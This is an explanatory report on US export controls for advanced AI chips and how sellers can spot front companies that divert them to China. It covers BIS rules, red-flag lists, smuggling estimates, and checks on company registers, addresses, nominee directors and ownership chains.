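# How to recognise front companies that buy controlled AI chips

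## The chip controls and why a buyer would hide behind another company

A front company buys goods in its own name while hiding who the real buyer is or where the goods will end up. In the AI chip trade, fronts exist because of US export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales of its most capable AI chips to China and some other countries unless the seller gets a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Buyers in China still want the chips, and some get them through a company elsewhere that poses as the user.

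An AI chip, or AI accelerator, does the heavy parallel arithmetic that AI models need. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips this report covers. Its H100, launched in 2022, is still the usual basis for comparison, although Nvidia has since released the H200 and the much faster B200, part of its Blackwell generation. Buyers usually order servers, typically with eight chips in each, rather than individual chips. A large AI project needs hundreds or thousands of these servers.

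### Which chips and servers the rules cover

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, give each type of sensitive product an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The most capable AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090.a. Computers and circuit boards that contain them fall under 4A090.a, so a controlled chip is still controlled when it is built into a server. Many AI servers also have encryption features that fall under a different heading of the EAR. BIS gives these servers codes ending in ".z", such as 5A002.z and 5A992.z, to show that they are classified under another heading but still meet the thresholds for the AI-chip controls.

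BIS measures chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its theoretical peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the operation, using whichever bit length gives the highest result. It excludes gains from skipping zeros in the data. Nvidia rates the most common version of the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832. A data-center chip comes under 3A090.a at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if its performance per area of silicon is high enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set its first limits on 7 October 2022, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them a year later.

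US law also applies to these chips abroad. Factories in Taiwan make most of them using US technology, so the EAR still apply when a dealer in Singapore ships a server to Thailand (a "reexport") or hands it to a new user in Singapore (an "in-country transfer").

### Where the chips go and who owns the buyer

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the destination and, separately, on where the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

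The chip controls apply mainly to Macau and the countries in the EAR's Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo. That group includes China, which for this purpose covers Hong Kong. Licence requirements also apply to Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which include much of Central Asia and the Middle East.

The headquarters rule dates from November 2023 and applies anywhere outside the United States. A company needs a licence to receive controlled chips if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. The Frankfurt subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore needs a licence for a server that a German-owned firm in the same city could buy without one. Exporters became unsure whether this requirement still applied after BIS decided not to enforce a broader 2025 rule, but BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it had never lapsed.

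The latest change is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that has been in force since 19 November 2026. (Its text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where most people write "AI".) The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that need a licence, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Diversion means moving goods to a user or country other than the one declared or permitted. The rule excludes recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent if the exporter reports the transaction, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

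The November rule also covers computing power that a customer rents over the internet. The law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that, since 2009, BIS had not considered providing such power an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not lawfully buy. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 units of TPP to or for companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, a D:5 country or Macau. That threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s (about 95 eight-chip servers) or about 330 B200s, at roughly 36,000 units each.

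Data centers networked to work as a single system count together towards the threshold. Morrison Foerster notes that the control also covers a data center that takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Operators that already had them on 19 November must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Commercial recommender systems, which pick products or posts for users of shops and social media, are exempt. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so details may still change.

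The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened one lawful route into China. Since 15 January, officials have judged some applications case by case instead of starting from a presumption of denial. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200 but excludes the B200. The applicant must also show, among other things, that US customers will not face a shortage, that an independent US laboratory will test each shipment, and that total shipments to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of the number sold for use in the United States.

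Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security (2026) calculated that this cap could allow up to 850,000 H200s into China. Far fewer have gone, about 40,000 by November according to the analyst Erich Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). The route also excludes Chinese-owned companies outside China, which still face a presumption of denial. Much of the motive for using a front therefore remains, because the best chips are still out of reach, as are most chips for a Chinese company's data centers in Southeast Asia.

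### The parties to an ordinary sale

Suppose a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur wants 32 servers with eight B200 chips each. Nvidia supplies the chips to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, which assembles and tests the machines. A distributor takes the order and quotes a price. The cloud company signs the contract and pays, which makes it the purchaser. A freight forwarder carries the crates to the ultimate consignee, the party listed as the final recipient on the export documents. The end user is whoever actually uses the chips.

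Here the cloud company is the purchaser, ultimate consignee and end user, even if the servers go to a building where it only rents space and power for them (colocation). Different companies can also hold these roles for legitimate reasons. For example, a leasing firm may buy servers that a university will receive and run, and the paperwork should then name both. Since 19 November, either sale would need a licence unless the US-headquarters exclusion applied.

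A front company usually acts as the purchaser. It places the order, declares itself the ultimate consignee and end user, and omits from the documents the company that is paying for the chips or will receive them. The chip maker and server maker may see nothing unusual, since they deal with a distributor or with a customer whose papers are in order. After delivery, the servers are shipped onward. In the largest US case so far, prosecutors allege that brokers sent most of one front's servers to China.

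A front company hides the facts about the real buyer that determine whether a sale needs a licence. Its address puts the declared destination outside China. Its registered owners put the ultimate parent outside China too, unless someone checks who is behind them. Its name does not appear on the Entity List, where BIS puts foreign parties that need a licence, which it often refuses. Before November 2026, a plausible Malaysian company with no visible Chinese parent could buy controlled chips without a licence. That gap has closed in the five named countries but remains open in many others, and the exclusion gives a front in Malaysia a reason to claim an American parent. The new limit on remote access gives Chinese customers a similar reason to hide their identity when they rent chips.

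Smuggling the chips can also be profitable. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. One batch of about 2,000 chips, worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price, reportedly sold for $103 million. Selling the chips inside China is legal under Chinese law, so the concealment only has to last until they arrive.

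### Fronts, shells, resellers and new cloud companies

A company is a front if it misleads the seller about who will use the chips or where they will go. Fronts are easy to confuse with other kinds of company, most of them lawful, because a company's size, age and staffing are only clues to whether it is misleading the seller.

| Company | Does it have real operations? | Who will use the chips? | What does the seller learn? |
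|---|---|---|---|
| Front company | Sometimes | A party it conceals, or a user in a place it conceals | A false user or destination |
| Shell company | No staff, premises or trade of its own | Nobody, if it only holds assets or shares | The truth, unless it is also a front |
| Honest reseller | Yes | Its customer | The customer's name and location |
| Honest new cloud company | Yes, though perhaps only just starting | The company itself, which rents computing power to others | Where the servers will run and, if asked, for whom |

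Many fronts are shells, because a shell is cheap to set up and easy to abandon. But companies also form shells for ordinary reasons, such as holding property or keeping one project's debts separate. Some suspected fronts also have a substantial business. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, rented Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. US officials suspect that some of its other chips went to China, which the company denies.

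New cloud companies are the hardest to tell apart from fronts. Many are a year or two old, have few employees and spend more on chips in one order than they have ever earned. A genuine one can say where the servers will run, who will pay for the power and which customers are waiting, and a genuine reseller can say whom it is buying for. Either may hesitate to name customers to a supplier that could poach them, so reluctance alone is weak evidence that a buyer is a front.

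### How many chips get through

Every figure for the scale of diversion is inferred from partial evidence. In the most fully documented estimate, Epoch AI researchers conclude that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a B200 counts as more than two. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

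The researchers made two estimates. On the export side, they added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to allow for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of grey-market dealers by the volume each might sell and added a margin for chips that bypass dealers, which gave about 700,000. The published figure blends the two estimates.

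The weakest input to Epoch AI's model is the share of diversion that comes to light. Epoch AI used a central value of 25 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed anything from 10 to 80 percent. Two of the listed cases, the allegations about Supermicro servers and about Megaspeed, account for roughly nine tenths of the total across all cases, and no court has ruled on either. Nvidia has since said that it located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. The model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

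Earlier estimates are lower but overlap with this one. Grunewald and Tim Fist's working paper, published by CNAS (2025), put the number for 2024 alone at around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the estimates are not fully independent and their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

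Customs records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Isabel Juniewicz considers this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Mishel Kondi (2026) also identified transshipment through Southeast Asia as a likely route, using the region's trade data and Chinese government and company records.

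Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give the newest figure, which is higher still. In *No Red Flags*, published on 4 December by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, they say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, far above that of an ordinary server. They count at least $11 billion of such goods in 2026 from public trade statistics alone. However, the customs category also covers general-purpose servers, and much of the firm's model is private. It is also hard to convert gigawatts into a number of H100s, because newer chips do more work per watt.

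None of these totals includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. In most of the alleged smuggling cases that Grunewald reviews, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had any clear business use for.

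## What counts as a red flag and what it obliges a seller to do

Under US export rules, an order much larger than the buyer's business can explain is a red flag. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* defines a red flag as any abnormal circumstance suggesting that goods may be going to an improper user, use or destination. A red flag obliges the seller to ask questions before shipping, but it does not prove diversion or forbid the sale. The duty to ask follows from how the rules define a seller's knowledge.

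### The knowledge standard

Some export rules apply whatever the seller believes. A distributor that ships B200 servers to Shanghai without a licence breaks them even if it thought it did not need one. A sale through a front company is harder to judge because a sale to the declared buyer and destination may not need a licence. Whether the seller has broken the rules then usually depends on what it knew about the real buyer and destination.

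The EAR forbid anyone from proceeding with a transaction if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Many restrictions on particular users and uses, including the November 2026 control on remote access, also depend on knowledge.

Part 772 of the EAR defines knowledge to include both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that a seller consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning the facts.

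This wider definition matters because a front's false paperwork leaves the seller uncertain about where the servers will go. If only certainty counted, that paperwork would protect the seller as well as the buyer. Suppose a buyer has no data center, cannot describe its customers and wants the crates left unopened in a warehouse near an airport. The distributor has no proof that the servers are going to China, but if it notices these signs and ships anyway, investigators can still argue that it was aware of a high probability of diversion.

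The definition gives no percentage for "high probability", so careful people can disagree about whether a set of facts amounts to one. BIS offers sellers a procedure to follow.

### The first four steps

BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, in Supplement No. 3 to Part 732 of the EAR, has six steps for sellers. The first four run from noticing a problem to getting the facts to someone who can act on them.

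The seller starts by looking for red flags. BIS's examples include a customer who declines installation included in the price, and 120-volt equipment going to a country that uses 220 volts. Its lists are illustrative, so a circumstance can be a red flag without appearing on them. In the web version, *Know your customer guidance*, BIS also tells sellers to search the government's lists of restricted parties. One of these is the Unverified List, which names parties whose good faith BIS checked but could not establish.

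If there is a red flag, the seller must inquire about the end use, the end user or the final destination. If there is no red flag and no specific rule requires a check, the seller has no duty to verify the customer's statements. It can rely on them and repeat them in its export documents.

A cloud company in Warsaw might order 32 servers and sign a statement that they will stay in Poland. If the order suits the company's business and nothing else looks odd, the seller may generally accept the statement. If the delivery address turns out to be a freight forwarder's warehouse, the seller can no longer rely on the statement alone and has to verify where the servers are going.

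Because the duty to inquire depends on information that reaches the seller, a seller could be tempted to learn as little as possible. The third step therefore forbids "self-blinding", or cutting off information that would arrive in the normal course of business. BIS gives the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the real end use or destination. Such a policy does not protect the company from liability, and BIS usually treats it as an aggravating factor. It can also be used as evidence of knowledge under Part 772, which covers deliberate avoidance. The company also loses the chance to hear an innocent explanation.

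The fourth step is to make sure that what employees know reaches senior officials who can evaluate it. A company can be liable for a violation because of something that only one employee knew. In a server sale, a salesperson may notice that the buyer is in an unusual hurry, a shipping clerk may see a late change of address, and an engineer may hear that the customer does not want help with installation. Each may see little reason for concern in that one fact. BIS advises companies to set up procedures for passing such facts on, and warns that failing to do so could itself count as self-blinding.

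The seller then reconsiders the sale and may go ahead if the answers explain the red flags. A later section covers what to do if they do not. The guidance does not change the EAR, but if a seller ships despite an unexplained red flag, officials may conclude that it had the knowledge that makes the sale a violation.

### The general list

Supplement No. 3 contains 29 red flags, many of them about military parts or chip factories. Eleven bear directly on sales of AI chips.

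Three of these flags describe a buyer that does not suit the product. The buyer has little or no business background (flag 4), the product does not fit its line of business (flag 2), or it wants the product without knowing how it performs (flag 6). BIS illustrates flag 2 with a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. A three-person furniture trader that orders 200 AI servers would be a close equivalent.

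Other flags arise during the sale. The customer may be reluctant to say what the product is for (flag 1) or evasive about whether it will stay in the country (flag 12). The customer may offer cash for a very expensive item when the terms call for financing (flag 5), or decline routine installation, training or maintenance (flag 7). A buyer that plans to ship the servers onward has little use for these services, although a large cloud company with its own engineers may decline them too. BIS also warns of vague delivery dates or out-of-the-way destinations (flag 8) and of a freight forwarder as the final destination (flag 9).

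Flag 21 covers orders in which the ultimate owner or user of the goods is uncertain. BIS's example is chip-making equipment going to a distributor that doesn't manufacture anything, but BIS also lists advanced computing items, because a seller would normally know who will use them. Flag 24 applies when a new customer shares senior managers or technical leaders with a company on the Entity List. The concern is greater if the seller used to supply the listed company with the same product, since the new customer may be continuing that company's work under another name.

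### The 2025 list for AI chips

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (13 May 2025) adds eleven red flags and seven due-diligence actions. BIS wrote it in response to diversion schemes it had identified in the AI chip trade.

These actions apply even without a red flag. BIS says companies should take them with new customers and when evaluating providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which rent out computing power. It recommends them especially outside Country Group A:1, which consists largely of US allies.

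The table groups the items from both lists by the trait they concern. Some items could go in more than one row, and flag 5 of the 2025 list appears twice because it covers two separate matters.

| Trait | General red flags | 2025 red flags | 2025 due-diligence actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and record | 4: Little or no business background | 1: Received no controlled AI chips before October 2022 | 1: Check the date of incorporation, for example whether it is after October 2022 |
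| Address and public presence | None of the eleven | 3: Home address and no other place of use, for more chips than one person would need<br>4: Little or no online presence, or suspicious differences between language versions of the website<br>7: Same address as a restricted party, or a similar one<br>8: End user's address is not its own premises, such as a law office or virtual office<br>9: Purchaser's address is in a country group that requires a licence | None |
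| Ownership and control | 24: Managers in common with an Entity List company | 5 (part): Seller cannot establish where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters | 2: Check the ownership structure for a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau |
| Capacity to run the chips | 6: Does not know how the product performs | 10: Data center lacks the power, cooling or space, or cannot confirm that it has them | 6: Get a written statement from the data center that it can run the servers and that the end user may operate there<br>7: Assess whether data centers can run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers, and look harder at those that can |
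| Order size and payment | 2: Product does not fit the business<br>5: Offers cash instead of financing | 2: Received AI chips before October 2022 but far more since<br>6: Consignee, such as a bank or mail center, has no evident need for many chips | 3: Check the end user and end use, including whether the order fits the business |
| End use | 1: Reluctant to explain the use<br>12: Evasive about domestic use or export<br>21: Ultimate owner or user uncertain | 11: IaaS provider cannot confirm that its users do not have their headquarters in China | 4: Tell customers which destinations require a licence<br>5: Get an end-user certification that names all the parties and the intended use |
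| Delivery and installation | 7: Declines installation or maintenance<br>8: Vague dates or an out-of-the-way destination<br>9: Freight forwarder as final destination | 5 (part): Delivery or installation address unknown | None separately, though BIS recommends site visits or independent auditors to confirm action 6 |

Several of the 2025 flags apply explicitly to American customers as well as foreign ones, so a seller cannot skip the questions just because the customer is American. Outside its numbered list, BIS also mentions two other warning signs, a phone number that does not match the country where the customer or end user is supposed to be and a customer's refusal to confirm the information the seller has asked for.

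### Changes since May 2025

In September 2025, BIS added flag 29 to its general list of red flags. It applied when a seller knew that a foreign party to the sale had owners on the Entity List or on a separate list of military end users. The seller had to work out how much of the company those owners held or, if it could not, obtain any licence that sales to those owners required. BIS suspended this provision in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. A seller that learns of such an owner still has good reason to ask questions under the general standard.

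Flag 28 covered companies that rent out computing power to train models whose weights fall under ECCN 4E091. BIS introduced it in the *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule removed that classification, so the flag no longer applies to anything. The November rule also amends Part 732, which contains the general list of red flags, so sellers should consult the current text. The flag numbers used here follow the version of 13 May 2026.

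The 2025 guidance is not part of the regulations, and parts of it are now out of date. Flag 9 and action 4 refer to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which do not include the five countries that BIS added in November. A buyer in Singapore does not meet flag 9 as written, even though most sales of these chips to Singapore now need a licence.

Flag 11 matters more now than when BIS wrote it. Renting chips to Chinese companies was then mainly a problem if the supplier knew that the resulting AI model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Since November, a supplier may need a licence because of the amount of computing power alone. The new limit also makes the threshold in action 7 of the 2025 guidance, which calls for extra scrutiny at 10 megawatts, look high. About 95 eight-chip H100 servers reach the limit, and at up to about 10 kilowatts each, they need only about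 one megawatt.

The November rule may also reduce how far a seller can rely on the buyer's word. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes it as requiring data centers, foundries and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in a D:5 country or Macau. Even before this rule, sellers could rely on a customer's statements only where no specific rule required a check. The November rule appears to require one for sales under the remote-access control, so for those sales a seller would have to check ownership even without a red flag.

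### What the lists leave out

Neither list mentions nominee directors, who hold a directorship on someone else's behalf. The closest items are flags 24 and 29 of the general list and action 2 of the 2025 guidance, and all three can miss a nominee. Flag 24 requires a link to an Entity List company, which a newly recruited nominee may not have. Flag 29 concerns owners and is suspended. Action 2 is to look for a parent company's headquarters, but if the registered shareholder is a private individual acting for someone else, the register shows no parent company. The wording of the November rule suits such cases better because it covers control as well as ownership.

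The lists also include few red flags about payment. They include cash payments but not payment by an unrelated company, even though someone has to fund a front's order. They also omit recent changes in a company's name, owners or line of business. A company founded in 2015 would pass the check on its incorporation date even if new owners had bought it last month and switched it from property management to cloud computing.

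The lists are less useful once the servers are installed. Flag 22 of the general list can apply if a customer asks for repairs to a server that probably lacked a required licence, but no flag directly covers servers that disappear from a data center. BIS also does not define terms such as "significant increase" and "large quantity", or say which red flags deserve the most weight.

### Red flags that many honest buyers meet

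Together, the first two flags of the 2025 list cover most buyers with growing businesses. A company meets flag 1 if it received no controlled AI chips before October 2022, which is true of almost every new cloud company and of a hospital or bank buying its first AI servers. A company meets flag 2 if it received some before then and has received far more since. Many established cloud companies meet this flag because demand for AI has grown so much since 2022.

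October 2022 is still a sensible cutoff, because the controls that created the motive for fronts began then. But a flag that fits most honest competitors as well as a front does little to tell them apart.

Other flags can fit legitimate buyers too. A start-up may have little business background, a one-page website and its lawyer's office as its address until it rents its own. Flag 9 applies to every purchaser in the country groups it names, so it is mostly a reminder to check for a licence. Flag 21 of the general list can apply to an honest reseller that has not yet named its customer.

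A few flags are less likely to come from an honest buyer. A buyer who plans to use 200 servers should be able to show that the building they are going to has enough power. It also has little reason to name a mail center as the final recipient, or to have hundreds of chips sent to a private house without having another site to run them.

The breadth of the 2025 list also weakens the general principle that a seller may take a buyer's word. If a first purchase of AI chips is a red flag, the seller has to inquire about nearly every new customer. That makes it harder for a front with tidy paperwork to avoid questions, but it may also lead a busy sales team to treat the questions as a formality and accept any answer.

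## Checking the company's age, address, directors and owners

A seller can use a company register to check some of a buyer's answers independently. In most countries a company exists only once a registrar has entered it, and anyone can read at least part of the entry, free or for a few dollars. BIS suggests asking customers for their line of business and website address, and new customers for a copy of their business licence. The seller can compare all of these with the register.

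Registrars mostly record what companies file and do little to verify it. The dates in a registry extract are usually the most reliable part, because the registrar notes when each filing arrived. The extract is therefore good evidence of when a company changed its registered details, but weaker evidence of who controls it.

### What a register extract contains

Company registers differ in how much they publish. An extract from Singapore's register lists directors and shareholders. A free search in Delaware gives little more than a company's name, formation date and registered agent (the person or firm that accepts legal papers for it). The British register is free and includes each company's past filings and its directors' other directorships.

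Suppose that in April 2026 a Singaporean company ordered 32 servers with eight B200 chips each, and the seller bought an extract.

| Entry | What the extract shows | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation date | 3 June 2015 | The company is older than the chip controls, but its present owners may not have been there long |
| Name | An interior-design name until 9 February 2026, then a cloud-computing name | Compare the date of the change with the date of the order |
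| Stated business | Data hosting | Check an older extract for what the company did before |
| Registered address | A suite belonging to a company-formation firm | Official letters go here, so ask where the staff and servers are |
| Directors | One Singapore resident, appointed on 9 February 2026 | Look up the person's other directorships |
| Shareholders | One company in the British Virgin Islands, since 9 February 2026 | Find out who owns that company |
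| Paid-up capital | S$10,000 | Ask who is paying for the order |

Together, these entries describe a business that in practice began on 9 February 2026, two months before it placed an order worth more than $10 million. Each entry is lawful and has innocent explanations.

Paid-up capital is the money shareholders have paid the company for their shares. It is a poor measure of a company's wealth, because Singapore, Hong Kong and Britain all let people form a company with a token amount, and a lender or parent company may pay for the chips. When a company with tiny paid-up capital places a very large order, the seller learns mainly that the money must come from somewhere else.

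A current extract often leaves out former directors, owners and lines of business. The seller may need the filing history or an older extract to see them, and in the example most of the useful evidence is in that history.

### Incorporation after October 2022

A company formed after October 2022, the cutoff in BIS's guidance, may have been set up to evade the chip controls. This is unlikely for an older company because the controls did not exist when it was formed.

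Because the cutoff is a fixed date, the test covers older companies each year. When BIS published it in May 2025, it covered companies less than about two years and seven months old. By December 2026, it also covers companies that have traded for four years.

Sellers can apply the same reasoning to later rule changes, such as the headquarters rule of November 2023 and the November 2026 exclusion for American-owned recipients. An American holding company that appeared a few weeks after the 2026 rule and has no other business warrants the same questions that BIS raises about companies formed after October 2022.

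An age check fails if someone buys an older company. Formation firms register "shelf companies" and leave them unused until a customer wants a company immediately. Owners of failed businesses also sometimes sell the empty company. In both cases, the incorporation date is genuine but predates the new owner's purchase.

A company's age is best counted from its last change of control. In the Singaporean example, the name, director and shareholder all changed on the same day. Accounts also help, since a dormant company typically files accounts showing no trade. In Britain, it can also describe its business with a code that means "dormant company". A buyer that claims ten years of trading should have tax returns, customer contracts or bank references from before the change.

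Legitimate companies also change owners and lines of business. CoreWeave, now one of the largest AI cloud companies, began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner called Atlantic Crypto. It could explain its move into AI because it already owned and ran large numbers of Nvidia chips.

### Shared, virtual and home addresses

A registered address is where a company receives official mail. Many companies use the address of the firm that formed them, so one building can be the registered address of a large number of businesses. An office building in Wilmington, Delaware, is the registered-agent address of hundreds of thousands of companies, including some of the largest in America.

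BIS treats it as a red flag when a company shares an address with any party on the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the Entity List with other US government lists, including the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and companies and the State Department's list of parties barred from the arms trade. The red flag applies whether the address is a small private office or a formation firm's suite, but a shared private office is much stronger evidence of a connection because many unrelated companies can use the same formation firm.

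A seller that finds a customer sharing an address with a company on the Entity List should count the companies at that address before deciding how much weight to give the match. If three companies share a rented room, the other two very probably know the listed company, but 5,000 companies may use a formation firm's address, and almost none of them need have any connection to the listed one. Some registers allow a search by address, and commercial databases cover many of the rest.

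A match at a crowded address can be much stronger evidence of a link if the two companies also share a director, telephone number or email domain, or filed their papers on the same day. Similar addresses are worth checking as well as identical ones, partly because a listed company's former staff might have opened a new company down the corridor.

Address searches often miss matches because the same address can be written in different ways. "Room 1204", "Rm 12-04" and "Flat 4, 12/F" may be the same place, and a Hong Kong building can have an English name, a Chinese name and a street number. The safest method is to search for the building first, then compare the floors and rooms by eye.

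Most Entity List entries name a party and give its known addresses. A seller does not need a licence merely because its customer shares one of those addresses, but it does have a red flag to resolve. In June 2024 BIS also began to list addresses without a company's name, starting with eight in Hong Kong that it linked to shell companies diverting goods to Russia. For these entries, the licence requirement applies to companies that use the address, including ones formed after BIS listed it. A search by company name alone will miss these entries.

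A virtual office provides an address, mail handling and perhaps a meeting room by the hour. BIS treats such an address as a red flag, but a small cloud company may have good reason to use one if its engineers work from home and its servers sit in a colocation building. The company should be able to give the seller that building's address. If it can give only the virtual office's address, the seller does not know where the chips are going.

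The red flag for home addresses does not apply to a founder who registers a start-up at home but sends 16 servers to a named data center. Maps, street photographs and the building's tenant directory usually show what kind of place an address is, and a call to the building manager can confirm whether the company has ever rented space there.

### Nominee directors

Singapore and Malaysia require a company to have at least one director who lives in the country, so a foreign founder often pays a formation firm to supply a nominee, which is lawful. The nominee has the same legal duties as any other director but usually agrees by private contract to follow the founder's instructions, and the founder may hold a power of attorney to sign for the company.

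When a director is a nominee, the company register lists the nominee and omits the person making the decisions. Since 2025, Singapore's public register has shown which directors are nominees, but not whom they act for.

The quickest check on a director is to search for their other posts. Someone who sits on the boards of 150 companies in unrelated trades, many of them at one formation firm's address, is almost certainly a professional nominee. The British register gives a director's month and year of birth, which helps to separate people with the same name. Without that detail, it can be hard to tell whether the posts listed under a common name belong to one person or dozens.

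If the person named on the register is a professional nominee, that explains why they know nothing about AI servers, but the seller still doesn't know who does. An honest buyer can say who instructs the nominee and let the seller speak to that person. The seller has more reason for concern if the nominee's other companies tend to close after a year or two, or if several of them have ordered chips.

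Informal nominees, such as friends, relatives or junior employees, are harder to find. They may hold only one directorship, so counting directorships may not identify them. In dealings with the company, the director may sign everything but never join a call, or may be unable to say how many servers the company has ordered, while someone with no stated position negotiates the price.

Flag 24 in BIS's *Part 732* covers management links to Entity List companies, which need a separate search. Flag 25 covers a new customer that asks for something the supplier designed or modified for a customer now on the list. Most AI servers are standard models, but a cluster can have an unusual network layout or cooling system. If a new customer asks for the same design a few months after BIS listed the original customer, it may be continuing the listed company's work.

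Some alleged fronts have no nominee. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes an indictment over an alleged plan to send chips to China through Thailand. It identifies one defendant, Tommy Shad English, as both chief executive and registered agent of a company in Georgia. One person often holds both roles in a small American business. A check for nominees would have found nothing wrong, because English was listed under his own name.

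### Tracing the owners

For AI chips, the legal purpose of the ownership check is to find out where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The seller starts with the buyer's shareholders. If one is a company, the seller gets that company's registry extract and repeats the step until the chain ends in individuals, a government or a company with widely traded shares.

A parent company can be registered in one country and have its headquarters in another. Alibaba's parent company, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou. A seller that checked only the Cayman register would record the wrong country for the headquarters, so it also has to find out where the parent's senior managers work.

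An ultimate parent is a company, and a beneficial owner is a person. A Singaporean company owned outright by a Chinese citizen living in Singapore therefore has no Chinese parent, despite its owner's nationality. But if the owner holds the shares on behalf of a company in Shenzhen, the declared ownership is false and the sale may need a licence. The seller needs to know whether the shareholder's money and authority are the shareholder's own.

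Public records often don't show who is at the end of a chain of ownership. The British Virgin Islands, where the shareholder in the example is based, does not publish companies' owners in its ordinary register. Britain publishes the names of people who hold more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes, or who control it in other ways, but relies heavily on what the company declares. The United States planned a confidential ownership database for law enforcement and banks, but in March 2025 it exempted American companies from reporting to it.

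The seller has to get the rest from the buyer. It helps to ask for a signed ownership chart, with a registry extract or share register for every company on it. Audited accounts can be a second source, because international accounting standards require a company to name its parent and ultimate controlling party. If the customer is not the end user, BIS also advises asking where the end user's parent is headquartered, since a hidden parent is just as much of a problem there.

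These checks matter for companies with American addresses too. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports on a CBS News investigation, which found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced AI chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Whether such deals are legal depends on the recipient, the date and any licence. A supplier that sees only a sale between two American companies may not learn that the chips are about to leave the country. Megaspeed's changes of ownership, covered later, raise similar difficulties in Singapore.

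### The 50 percent affiliates rule

Adding a company to the Entity List has not traditionally restricted its subsidiaries, which are legally separate companies. BIS tried to change this on 30 September 2025 with what traders call the affiliates rule. It extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly.

The rule adds the listed parties' stakes together. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a buyer and another owns 25 percent, the total is 55 percent, so the buyer is restricted. The rule also counts stakes held through majority-owned companies. Suppose a listed company owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 50 percent of the buyer. The rule treats the holding company as restricted and counts its whole 50 percent stake, rather than multiplying the two stakes to get 30 percent, so the buyer is restricted too.

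Under red flag 29, sellers had to work out the listed owners' share of a company or get any licence required. This duty had no minimum stake. Under BIS's wording, it applied if a seller knew of a 10 percent stake, although a stake of that size did not trigger the rule itself.

Neither the rule nor flag 29 is in force now, because BIS suspended both and later moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Copies of the regulations from before the extension still show the November date. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the two countries, so the next decision may depend on diplomacy as much as on enforcement. Without another extension, the rule will return when the suspension ends. BIS may also revise the rule, as it has promised to consider public comments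 in future rulemaking.

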